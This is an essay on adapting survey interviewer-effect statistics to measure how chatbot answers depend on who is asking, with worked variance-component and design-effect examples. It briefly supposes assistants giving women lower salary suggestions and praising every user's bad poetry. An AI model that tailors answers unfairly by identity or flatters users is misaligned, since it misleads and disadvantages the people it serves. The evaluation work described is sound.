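# Measuring how much deployed assistants' answers depend on who is asking

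## Interviewer effects in surveys and their counterpart in chatbots

An interviewer effect is the part of a survey's recorded answers that depends on which interviewer asked the questions. In 1929, Rice observed that interviewers used their own frameworks to interpret the situation of homeless people (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016, *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*). Statisticians have since learned to measure the effect by splitting the variation in answers into parts from different sources, fitting models to those parts and, where they can, assigning respondents to interviewers at random.

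Chatbots pose a similar problem. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model, which generates the text, and a product around it, which may give the model the user's name, notes on earlier chats and other personal details. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers. A user-conditioned shift is any difference in an assistant's answers that comes from who is asking. Measuring how large these shifts are, across all of an assistant's users and everything they ask, is much the same problem as measuring interviewer effects, so survey researchers' tools are an obvious place to start.

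### Two ways an interviewer can change the answers

Interviewers administer the same questionnaire differently. One may drop the same word from a question every time, while another may "help" respondents with an ambiguous phrase (Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie, *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*). An interviewer's presence can also affect the answers. For example, young respondents may answer some questions differently in front of an older person. Either way, people who had the same interviewer give answers that are more alike than would be expected by chance.

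In the spring of 2021, 31 interviewers for the Arab Barometer, an opinion survey of the Middle East and North Africa, questioned 1,193 people in Jordan face to face. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (Yu, Elliott and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that 40% of the respondents said the country guaranteed media freedom to a great or medium extent. That percentage had a standard deviation of 19 points across interviewers. Each interviewer questioned about 38 people, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 8 points (the square root of 0.40 × 0.60 / 38). Something besides chance therefore contributed to the variation, though it may not have been the interviewers.

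Survey researchers distinguish two forms of interviewer effect. In the first, individual interviewers have small quirks that push answers up or down, and over a large staff these roughly cancel. The survey's average may still be right, but it is less certain than the number of respondents suggests. Researchers usually measure this variance with the intraclass correlation (ρ), the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers. A ρ of zero means that the interviewers had no effect on the variance of the answers, according to Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)*.

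The other form is a difference in means. A trait that many interviewers share, such as race, sex or age, shifts answers in one direction, and these shifts cancel only if the staff is balanced. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), the report of a long research programme at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), illustrates this with an invented case that uses political party instead of a visible trait. Republican interviewers record 57% support for the Republicans and Democratic interviewers record 47%, from equivalent samples. If each side errs by the same amount, the true figure is 52%. A staff that is 60% Republican would report 53%, and hiring more interviewers in the same proportions would not reduce this error.

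Race is the interviewer trait with the longest research record. As early as April 1942, NORC compared the answers Black respondents gave to Black and white interviewers. In *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988) used data from the American National Election Studies and found that Black respondents were much more likely to express warmth and closeness toward whites when the interviewer was white. Their expressions of warmth toward Black people did not depend on the interviewer's race.

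In a 2016 telephone survey by Pew Research Center (2017), 66% of white respondents who thought their interviewer was Black said that race relations came up at least sometimes in conversations with family and friends, compared with 53% of those who thought the interviewer was white. This was not an experiment, so perceived race may not have caused the difference. Respondents guessed the interviewer's race by voice, and people who often talk about race may guess differently from people who don't. Pew also found that answers differed by perceived race on some sensitive questions but not on others.

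The 13-point gap also shows how the two forms relate. Suppose that the gap is real, that half of a survey's interviewers are Black and half white, and that interviewers differ in no other way. The difference between the two groups would then account for about 1.8% of the total variance in answers to that question, a ρ of 0.018, which is ordinary by the standards of the survey literature. A ρ that looks negligible can therefore accompany a group difference that most people would want to know about, so a study that reports only one of the two numbers can mislead readers.

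### How large interviewer effects usually are

Most published values of ρ are small. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, report values from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt put most values between 0 and 0.05, but add that some countries in the European Social Survey have much higher ones.

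Interviewer effects depend on the setting and the kind of question. In the older studies that Yu and colleagues review, ρ ran from 0.005 to 0.102 in face-to-face surveys and from 0.0018 to 0.0184 in surveys from central telephone rooms, where supervisors can listen in. Brunton-Smith and colleagues cite findings that effects are larger for attitude questions than for questions about age or household, and larger than average for sensitive questions and for open questions, where the interviewer writes down the answer in the respondent's own words. The highest values come from tasks in which the interviewer does more than ask questions, such as biometric measurements, for which *The anchoring method*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, cites correlations of around 0.30.

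Even small values of ρ matter, because each interviewer conducts many interviews. Olson and colleagues note that with a ρ of 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer, the variance of an average nearly doubles. Users of survey data seldom take this into account. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles from 2013 that drew on the European Social Survey and found the word "interviewer" in 13 of them, never in connection with interviewer effects.

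Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, examined nine surveys and found that the 30 to 40 interviewers on a typical survey are too few for a stable estimate of ρ. Their pooled estimates were somewhat lower than those in earlier work. A single published ρ for a single question is therefore weak evidence, and the general range of estimates is more informative than any one estimate.

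### Why respondents need random assignment

The Jordanian survey also recorded each respondent's sex. Interviewers cannot affect this, so the proportion of men should have varied between them only by chance, again with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 29 points, so some interviewers evidently spoke mostly to men and others mostly to women. If Jordanian men and women differ in their views of the press, part of the 19-point spread in answers about media freedom comes from differences between respondents rather than from the interviewers' influence.

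The remedy is to give each interviewer a random share of the same sample. The idea is usually credited to the Indian statistician Mahalanobis (1946), in *Recent experiments in statistical sampling in the Indian Statistical Institute*. Course material from India's Consortium for Educational Communication dates the technique to the 1930s and explains that the researcher draws two or more subsamples by the same scheme, so that each alone gives a valid estimate for the whole population. If each subsample goes to a different interviewer, the results should differ only by chance, and any further disagreement comes from the interviewers. Statisticians call this interpenetrated assignment because the interviewers' territories overlap completely, whereas normally each interviewer would have a separate district.

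Travel makes it expensive to assign interviewers to respondents at random across a whole country. Beullens and Loosveldt say that nationwide face-to-face surveys can manage random assignment only within a town or a small area. When each interviewer works a single district, researchers cannot separate the interviewer's effect from the district's. Brunton-Smith and colleagues note that much of the evidence on ρ therefore comes from telephone surveys, where any interviewer can call any number.

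Even in telephone surveys, interviewers may not get a random set of respondents. *The anchoring method* lists some of the reasons: daytime interviewers reach more people who are out of work, supervisors pass difficult respondents to experienced staff, and some interviewers are better at persuading people to take part. The Jordanian survey also had a telephone arm, with 13 interviewers and 1,212 respondents. The proportion of men varied by only 4 points across interviewers, about what chance would produce, but the proportion living in the central region varied by 26 points.

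Without random assignment, researchers adjust statistically for what they know about the respondents, which removes only the differences that were recorded. Yu and colleagues adjust for age, sex, marital status, household size and region. Brunton-Smith and colleagues report that results from this approach follow patterns similar to those from randomised designs, but they say it cannot guarantee an unbiased estimate.

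### The user as interviewer

The survey tools can be applied to chatbots by treating the user as the interviewer and the assistant as the respondent. All the answers one user receives then correspond to all the answers one interviewer collects, and the counterpart of ρ is the share of the variance in an assistant's answers that lies between users. This correspondence is a proposal rather than an established method, since nobody appears to have published such an estimate from a chatbot's logs. It is also imperfect, though most of the differences favor the researcher.

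The disadvantage is that users write their own questions. Survey organisations train interviewers to read each question exactly as written, so different respondents answer the same questions. An assistant is a single respondent answering different questions from each user. Suppose a nurse asks mostly about drug doses and a retired man asks mostly about holidays. The nurse will get far more warnings, and a naive calculation would find a large variance between the two users even if the assistant had no idea who either of them was. The Jordanian men and women presented the same problem. Surveys need to assign respondents to interviewers at random, and the equivalent for an assistant is to assign questions to users at random. Real users will not accept a random question in place of their own, but researchers can approximate this by resending logged questions to the model, each under a randomly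 chosen identity.

That is possible because one model can answer the same question for every user. A survey respondent normally answers once, to one interviewer, and nobody can observe what the same person would have told someone else. Beullens and Loosveldt mention repeat interviews by a different interviewer as an alternative to random assignment, but these require a survey that returns to the same people, who by then have already thought about the question. A researcher with access to a model can send it one question with a thousand different users' details attached, and once more with no details. The attempts don't affect one another, provided the researcher keeps them out of the model's input. The comparison then holds the question and the respondent fixed and varies only the asker. It can even detect a shift that affects a few users on a few questions, which a survey could hardly do.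 The model must stay the same throughout, however, and companies do change their models, sometimes without much notice.

The answers also vary by chance. A language model typically builds its text piece by piece, with a weighted random draw at each step, so the same input can produce different answers. Because of this sampling noise, a single pair of answers is weak evidence that an assistant's answers depend on who is asking. If an assistant advises Anna to take a job and Ahmed to turn it down, asking again might produce the opposite advice for each.

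However, a researcher can draw a chatbot's answer to the same question many times, whereas the corresponding noise in a survey respondent's answers stays mixed up with everything else about that person. Suppose the researcher sends the question 20 times with each user's details, and 14 of the answers to Anna but only 9 of those to Ahmed recommend the job. The gap is 25 points, with a standard error of about 15, so it could well be luck. With 200 draws for each user and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 5 points and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. More draws would reduce the noise further, as far as the budget permits.

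### How an assistant receives information about the user

A human respondent sees or hears the interviewer, but a language model has only its input. In most chats, this input is a long text that the product assembles before each answer. It includes the user's current question. Anything else in it about the user is the user context, which can come from several sources.

Some information about the user comes from the account. A product can insert the account holder's name into the instructions that precede the conversation, and a name often suggests sex, ethnicity or rough age. Many products also let people write custom instructions that are added to every new chat. For example, a user might write that she is a retired engineer and wants short answers. Memory features add material that the user did not write for this purpose, either by saving notes about earlier conversations or by searching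 those conversations for relevant passages. A question about dinner may therefore be accompanied by the information that the user is diabetic and recently divorced.

The conversation is another source. Products generally send the model the earlier turns of a chat with each new message, so a remark about a pregnancy ten messages ago is still there when the user asks about headache tablets. Coding agents, which let a model read and edit the files on a user's computer, have further sources. The agent's settings or a project's change history may contain an e-mail address, which can reveal a name and an employer even when the user has only asked for a bug fix.

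Writing style is harder to deal with. Spelling, dialect and vocabulary hint at a user's education, age and native language, but they are part of the question, so they are not user context in the strict sense. They can still cause a user-conditioned shift. Swapping the name and deleting the memory leaves them in place, and rewriting the question to remove them changes the question. The interviewer's voice is a close parallel in telephone surveys. Pew's respondents formed their impressions of race from it, and a survey organisation can't easily remove it and keep the interviewer. Most of an assistant's other sources of information about the user are separate pieces of text, which a researcher with control of the input can add or delete one at a time to see which of them changes the answer.

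### Why the definition of a shift is neutral

Survey researchers usually treat interviewer effects as error. For factual questions this is clearly right, because the number of hours somebody worked last week does not depend on who asks. It is less simple for opinions. The Jordanian survey randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or a telephone interview. By telephone, 59% said that the country guaranteed media freedom to a great or medium extent, against 40% in person. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more critical in-person answers may be more honest, given the country's authoritarian government. The experiment establishes that the setting affected people's answers, but not which set of answers to believe.

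With assistants, many shifts are what the user wants. A nurse and a worried parent who ask about the same drug should probably get different explanations, and a user who has asked for metric units should get them. Other shifts are hard to defend, such as a higher estimate of a fair salary for a man than for a woman with the same job and experience. Many fall in between, and it is not obvious, for example, how far an assistant should adjust its advice on a risky investment because the user is 70. The term "user-conditioned shift" covers all of these cases. Judging whether a given shift is justified also requires a standard for what the right answer would have been.

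The definition also leaves out any distortion that is the same whoever is asking. Around 1950, many of NORC's interviewers reported that respondents suspected them of being Communist agents, and one in Brooklyn was accused of spying in three different places. If that fear had made all respondents equally more guarded with every interviewer, comparing interviewers would not have revealed it. Similarly, an assistant that praised every user's bad poetry equally would show no user-conditioned shift.

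## Splitting the variation in answers into parts

Variance is defined for numbers, but a chatbot's answers are text, so a researcher has to score the answers before measuring their variance. The choice of scoring method affects how much the answers appear to depend on who is asking.

If a question has a known answer, the assistant can score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Refusals can be scored the same way. Open-ended answers usually need a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, for example by rating how cautious the advice is from 1 to 10.

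Lists are harder to analyze. Suppose an assistant recommends five books to each user. The researcher could record a 0 or 1 for whether each book appears in each user's list, but would then need a separate analysis for every book. Counting how many of a user's books also appear in the stateless answer, the one the assistant gives without any user context, produces one number per user but loses detail. Two users whose lists each share three books with that answer would get the same count, even if their lists had nothing else in common.

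A coarse score can also hide a shift. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied a system that chooses remedies for consumers' complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and locations. In one set of rewrites, the system preferred the same remedy in all 36 styles for 63% of complaints. But in about a quarter of those complaints, the probability it gave to a payment varied by more than 10 percentage points across styles.

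### The crossed model

Suppose an assistant answers every question for every user, several times over. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and they write each score as a sum:

Y(u,q,r) = μ + user(u) + question(q) + interaction(u,q) + noise(u,q,r)

Here Y(u,q,r) is the score of the r-th answer to question q for user u, and μ is the overall average. The user term is how far one user's scores are above or below μ across all questions, and the question term is the same quantity for one question across all users. The user-by-question interaction is the remaining difference specific to one user on one question. For example, an assistant might be more cautious when a pregnant user asks about headache tablets, but not when she asks about train times. The last term is sampling noise.

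The model treats users and questions as random samples from larger populations, and it assumes the terms are uncorrelated. The variance of a single score is then the sum of four variance components: V(user), V(question), V(interaction) and V(noise). The counterpart of the interviewers' ρ is V(user) divided by that sum.

The variance of the users' average scores would overstate V(user). Those averages would differ even if the assistant ignored who was asking, because each rests on a limited number of noisy answers. Analysis of variance corrects for this with mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of deviations that are free to vary. With U users, Q questions and R answers to each combination, the mean squares have these expected values:

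| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Users | U − 1 | V(noise) + R·V(interaction) + Q·R·V(user) |
| Questions | Q − 1 | V(noise) + R·V(interaction) + U·R·V(question) |
| Interaction | (U − 1)(Q − 1) | V(noise) + R·V(interaction) |
| Noise | U·Q·(R − 1) | V(noise) |

The interaction contributes to the users' mean square because the questions are only a sample. If an assistant happens to be especially cautious with one user on the questions in the study, her average will be high, even if it would be ordinary on other questions. Writing MS for a mean square, the researcher can obtain each component by subtraction, starting from the bottom row:

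- V(noise) = MS(noise)
- V(interaction) = (MS(interaction) − MS(noise)) / R
- V(question) = (MS(question) − MS(interaction)) / (U·R)
- V(user) = (MS(user) − MS(interaction)) / (Q·R)

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, four users each ask an assistant the same three health questions, and the assistant answers each question twice for each user. A judge model scores every answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it urges the user to see a doctor.

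| User | Tight chest | Lasting cough | Sore throat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 7, 7 | 7, 5 | 2, 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5, 7 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Each user's average comes from six answers, so the sum of squares for users is 6 × [(6 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (4 − 5)²] = 12. With 3 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 4.

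Each question's average comes from eight answers, so the sum of squares for questions is 8 × [(7 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (3 − 5)²] = 64. With 2 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 32.

**Interaction.** Anna's average is one point above the overall average, and the tight-chest question's average is two points above it. Without an interaction, her expected score on that question would be 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Her two answers average 9, a deviation of +1. Across the three questions, the deviations are +1, −1 and 0 for Anna, 0, +1 and −1 for Ben, −1, 0 and +1 for Chloe, and 0 throughout for Dev. The squared deviations add up to 6, and each applies to two answers, so the sum of squares is 2 × 6 = 12. With 6 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 12 / 6 = 2.

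**Noise.** In six of the twelve cells, the two answers agree. In the other six, each answer is one point from the cell's average, which gives a sum of squares of 6 × (1² + 1²) = 12. With 12 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 1.

The four sums add up to 100, which is also the total of the squared deviations of all 24 scores from 5. The components are then:

- V(noise) = 1
- V(interaction) = (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5
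- V(question) = (32 − 2) / 8 = 3.75
- V(user) = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

The total is 5.58, so ρ for users is 0.33 / 5.58, or 6%. The user and the interaction together account for 0.83 / 5.58, or 15%. The second figure better measures how much the scores depend on who is asking, because it includes shifts that affect only some questions.

Neither percentage is directly comparable with the ρ of about 0.02 typical of surveys. Survey researchers calculate ρ for one question at a time, so their denominator excludes differences between questions. Without V(question), the total in the example falls to 1.83, and the user and the interaction account for 45% of it. A survey's denominator also includes real differences between respondents, which are absent here because the assistant is the only respondent. Anyone who reports a ρ for a chatbot should therefore state what the denominator includes and also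 give the components in the units of the score.

The example is also far too small to show whether the assistant treats users differently on average, and a real study needs many more users. Even if the assistant treated all users the same on average, a table of this size would give a ratio of the users' mean square to the interaction mean square of 2 or more about 22% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores.

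### Why one answer per question is not enough

One assistant might always give the same answer to the same input but tailor its advice to each user on each question. Another might ignore who the user is and give answers that vary at random. If a researcher collects only one answer for each user and question, both assistants can produce exactly the same table. When R is 1, the bottom row of the mean squares disappears, and the remaining interaction row has an expected value of V(noise) + V(interaction), which no calculation can separate into its two parts.

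With only the first answer in each cell of the example, the combined mean square for interaction and noise is 2.56, and the estimate of V(user) is −0.11, an impossible value for a variance. With only the second answers, the two figures are 1.22 and +0.33. Negative estimates are common when a component is small, and researchers usually set them to zero.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *Brittlebench*. They changed the wording of benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and found that up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly was within questions rather than between them. They ran each version only once, so they treat this share as an upper bound on the effect of wording. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 language models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as morality and concreteness, five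 times each. Their equation is the crossed model with language models in place of users. The interaction between model and word averaged 16.9% of the variance, and the repeated ratings let them separate it from noise.

Studies of people use repeated answers in the same way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses answers from two occasions to separate a person's stable leanings on particular survey questions from noise, and counts as stable only what the two sets of answers have in common.

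Some researchers try to avoid the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This reduces the noise but may not remove it. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that the way hardware groups and orders its calculations can still change the output. Answers produced at temperature zero may also differ from those users receive if the product runs at a higher temperature.

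Each cell needs at least two answers, but beyond that, adding questions is usually better than adding repeats. The error variance of one user's average is V(interaction)/Q + V(noise)/(Q·R). More repeats shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. With the components from the example and 30 answers per user, the error variance is 0.20 for three questions asked ten times each and 0.07 for fifteen questions asked twice each.

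### Errors made by the judge

A judge model adds variation of its own, some of which is harmless. If one judge scores every answer and takes two points off each, comparisons between users stay the same. If the judge is strict about one question, that also has little effect on these comparisons, as long as every user asks that question equally often.

Random inconsistency is more of a problem. A judge may give the same answer a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next, and in the crossed model this variation becomes part of V(noise). Scoring every answer twice makes it possible to estimate this variation and subtract it. If two scorings of the same answer in the example had a variance of 0.4, the assistant would be responsible for only 0.6 of the noise. Inconsistent scoring also lowers ρ. A worse judge that added 5 to the noise variance would cut the users' share from 6% to 3%, even though the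 assistant treated them the same as before.

The most serious error is a judge-by-user interaction, where one judge is harsher than the others on particular users' answers, perhaps because the answers contain clues to who the user is. With a single judge, this looks the same as a user-conditioned shift. Detecting it requires several judges to score the same answers, and even then a bias they all share will go unnoticed.

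Judges can disagree a great deal. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three judge models to score 141 answers from four assistants on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's average score. Disagreement between judges about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge added 12.4%. Because these are shares of the variance of an average, they understate sources of variation that averaging reduces. Variation between repeated runs, for example, contributed less than 0.5%, even though it caused much of the variation in individual scores.

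Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score the same 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures. On average, differences between the transcripts explained 34.4% of the variance, differences between the models explained 33.4%, and interaction and noise together made up the other 32.2%. Transcripts explained 74% of the variance for sentiment, but only 4% for the proportion of words that named something specific, such as a person or a date. The second measure came with an explicit counting rule, so precise instructions do not guarantee agreement.

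A difference in how strictly judges score can also change a study's conclusions. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants encourage emotional attachment and dependence, using a language model to play the users. Two judges ranked the 800 conversations similarly (correlation 0.80), but their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. One judge gave the lowest possible score to 52.4% of the assistants' turns and the other to 8.9%, so the first judge's scores had less room to differ between the harmless conversations and the others. A judge's strictness therefore cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same along the whole scale.

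### How ρ affects averages from a log

A user component makes averages from a chatbot's log less certain, just as interviewers do in a survey. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and suppose that each user has m conversations. The covariance between any two scores from the same user is ρσ². The sum of that user's scores therefore has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the user's average:

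(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the scores were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and it stays the same when the researcher averages over many users. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and apply it to a telephone survey. With a ρ of only 0.01 and 70 interviews per interviewer, the design effect is 1 + 69 × 0.01 = 1.69.

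For a log with a ρ of 0.02 and 50 conversations per user, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, the same near-doubling that Olson and colleagues describe for interviewers. If the log has 1,000 users, its 50,000 conversations carry about as much information as 25,000 independent ones. If the assistant refuses 10% of requests, the usual 95% margin of error would be 0.26 percentage points, but the correct one is 0.37. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same people would raise the effective number only to about 45,500, less than double. Adding new users would help far more. Real users differ widely in how much they chat, so real logs need a more general version of the formula.

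The design effect also applies when comparing groups of users, such as men and women, because all of a person's conversations belong to the same group. An analyst who treats every conversation as independent will find too many significant differences. The user term cancels if each user contributes to both sides of the comparison, as when a company compares two versions of its assistant using the same people.

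It doesn't matter for this purpose whether one user's scores are similar because of who is asking or because of what that person asks. But a measure of user-conditioned shift has to separate the two, as Schnell and Kreuter separated the effects of interviewers and neighbourhoods in Germany. They used interpenetrated assignment in 160 places and found that interviewers contributed more than neighbourhoods to the similarity of answers on most questions about fear of crime.

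### How a small share can hide a large gap

Suppose half of an assistant's users belong to one group and half to another, and the groups' average scores differ by δ. Each group's average is then δ/2 from the overall average, so the gap adds (δ/2)² = δ²/4 to the variance between users.

This is why the 13-point gap in Pew's telephone survey would come to only about 1.8% of the variance. Suppose an assistant suggests salaries to job applicants, and its suggestions across all jobs and users have a standard deviation of $20,000. If it suggests $4,000 more to men than to women with the same qualifications, δ²/4 is 4 million and the total variance is 400 million. The gap accounts for only 1% of the variance, but few women would consider $4,000 a year negligible.

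A gap that affects a smaller group is even easier to miss. If the group makes up a proportion p of users, a gap of δ adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. If the same assistant suggested $20,000 less to one user in fifty, the gap would account for only 2% of the variance. A researcher who already suspects that a particular group gets different answers should therefore estimate the difference in means directly. The variance component is more useful for finding shifts that nobody thought to look for or that don't correspond to any known group.

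Group averages have the opposite weakness, because shifts in different directions cancel out. In Priest's main test, payment rates for groups with different writing styles never differed by more than half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint written in different styles got different payment decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Much of this probably came from chance features of the wording rather than from the type of writer the style suggested, but losing a refund harms the complainant either way.

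### What researchers have found in language models' answers

Most published variance decompositions of language models' output concern prompts, models and repeated draws. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models 10 versions of a request for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers to each. They scored every answer for the originality of its ideas and for the number of ideas:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
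|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated draws | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same answers divide into very different shares of variance depending on how they are scored. A study of one deployed assistant would have no variance between models, so the other shares would be larger. Without the models' row, differences between repeated draws account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% in the number of ideas. A study that counted ideas with only one draw per user would therefore mostly measure chance.

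Questions with right and wrong answers show a different pattern. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the variance due to questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such paired comparisons, the noise from sampling repeated answers to the same question is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison of two versions of a model during training, it was about six times as large. Two users of the same assistant should be at least as easy to compare this way, since the same model answers both.

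Answers to opinion questions can be noisy too. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put 10 questions from international values surveys to 12 models. In 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, the variation from repeated runs and rewording exceeded the spread between models.

None of these studies includes the user as a source of variance. Other studies include personas, but as roles for the model to play. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated conversations accounted for about 7%. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a persona's attributes explained about 70% of the variance in answers from two models that stood in for survey respondents, compared with 19% among real people. So personal details in a prompt can have a very large effect when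 the model's task is to imitate the person they describe, but an assistant's answers may not change nearly as much when that person asks it for help.

Singh and colleagues used four simulated users, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed man of 58, and treated the user as a random effect in their statistical model. After allowing for the assistant and the kind of pressure the user applied, the user accounted for 3.1% of the remaining variance. The standard deviation between users was about 20% of the residual standard deviation, above the 15% limit that the researchers had set in advance for calling the effect negligible. Four users are very few for estimating a variance, and the model had no term for users who affected some assistants more than others.

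The closest thing to a user-by-question decomposition is Priest's. It covers 1,000 complaints in all 36 styles, with two rewriting models and six option orders, but has only one score for each combination. The type of writer suggested by the style accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variance within complaints. Almost all of this was interaction, with styles that mattered only for particular complaints contributing 1.5%. A general advantage or disadvantage for some styles contributed 0.04%, so an analysis of each style's average would have found almost no effect. The system did respond to the facts of a complaint, and changing them moved its scores 75 times as much as the largest gap between groups.

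The 1.6% may be too low. Another 39% of the variance was specific to the combination of complaint, style and rewriting model. Most of that probably comes from accidental phrasing, but some could come from further effects of the writer's apparent identity. Priest could not separate the two because each model had rewritten each complaint only once per style. The writers were also invented, and the system decided complaints rather than chatting with the people who made them.

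Studies of real people have not yet estimated a user variance component either. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) analyses conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which the same people talk to several models. It tests whether answers differ between identity groups but doesn't estimate how much they vary from one user to the next. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT users pasted the same 13 questions into their own accounts. This design crosses users with questions, as a variance model requires. Researchers could estimate all four components from such data if they collected two or more independent answers to each question from each account.

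## Multilevel models for uneven chatbot logs

The calculations for a crossed design assume a complete table, in which every user has asked every question equally often. In a real chatbot log, nearly all of that table is empty because two people seldom type the same question. Usage also varies, with some people trying an assistant once and others using it all day. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses WildChat-4.8M, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models. Before their analysis, the researchers removed 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each.

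Survey researchers had a milder version of this problem, because interviewers complete different numbers of interviews in different places. Brunton-Smith and colleagues describe how the field moved from analysis of variance to multilevel models, which better account for non-random assignment and better show whether traits such as an interviewer's age matter. Fitting a multilevel model usually means searching for the variances that make the recorded answers most probable. This works with any number of answers per user.

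### Heavy users and the design effect

In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot from a Singapore company, for 18 days in December 2025. These users had 16,511 sessions, an average of 1.7 each, with a new session starting after any gap of at least 30 minutes. They averaged 10.8 exchanges (a message and its reply) with a standard deviation of 41.4, so a few people must have chatted far more than the rest.

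The usual design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, assumes that every user has the same number of exchanges, m. When the counts differ, Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, replace m with the sum of the squared counts divided by the total count. In the Agnes log this comes to about 170. If any two exchanges with the same user had a correlation, ρ, of 0.02, the design effect would be 4.4, whereas using the average of 10.8 exchanges per user would give 1.2. The log's 103,000 exchanges would then carry as much information as about 23,500 independent ones, rather than the 86,000 implied by the average.

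### The terms of the model

Suppose a researcher records whether each answer in a log recommends seeing a professional, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The following multilevel logistic model is a proposal that adapts the survey version to this task:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β + user(u) + type(t) + version(v) + conversation(u,c)

P is the probability of a 1, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. Log-odds can take any value, so the effects can add up to any total without pushing P below 0 or above 1. The constant β sets the overall level, and the other terms are:

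- **User:** how far the log-odds are above or below average for one user, across everything that person asks.
- **Question type:** the same quantity for a type of question, such as medication, travel or code. It replaces the question term of the crossed design because individual questions rarely recur.
- **Model version:** the difference between the versions of the assistant that were running during the log.
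- **Conversation within user:** whatever the answers in one conversation have in common, such as their subject. The researcher has to score at least two answers in many of the conversations to estimate it.

There is no separate term for noise. Once the model has set P, the outcome is like the toss of a weighted coin.

The user, type and conversation terms are random effects. The model treats them as independent draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates each distribution's variance. There are usually too few versions to estimate their variance well. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the variance between AI models from only six of them and warns that the estimates are indicative rather than precise. Giving each version its own constant, known as a fixed effect, is safer. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) did this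 for six chatbots in 4,200 simulated conversations, with random effects for the 30 invented users and for the conversations.

The model also needs a term for anything else the company varies between users. Agnes AI randomly gave about half of its new users a warm, chatty persona and the rest a concise one, and each user kept the same persona. Without a term for persona, its effect on the answers would add to the estimated variance between users, even though the assignment had nothing to do with who they were.

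The choice of question types also affects σ²(user), the variance of the user term. Li and colleagues sorted exchanges into carrying out tasks, socialising and seeking knowledge. With types this broad, one person might ask about cancer and another about vitamins within the same type, and the difference in warnings would add to σ²(user). Finer types reduce this problem, but fewer users then share each one. Some differences between users' questions will remain under any classification, so σ²(user) measures more than user-conditioned shift.

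### Estimates for people who chat little

Suppose the average user has a 10% chance of getting the recommendation, and the user effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. About two thirds of users then have a chance between 6% and 15%. With no other terms in the model, it would produce these estimates:

| User's conversations | Recommendations | Raw rate | Model's estimate |
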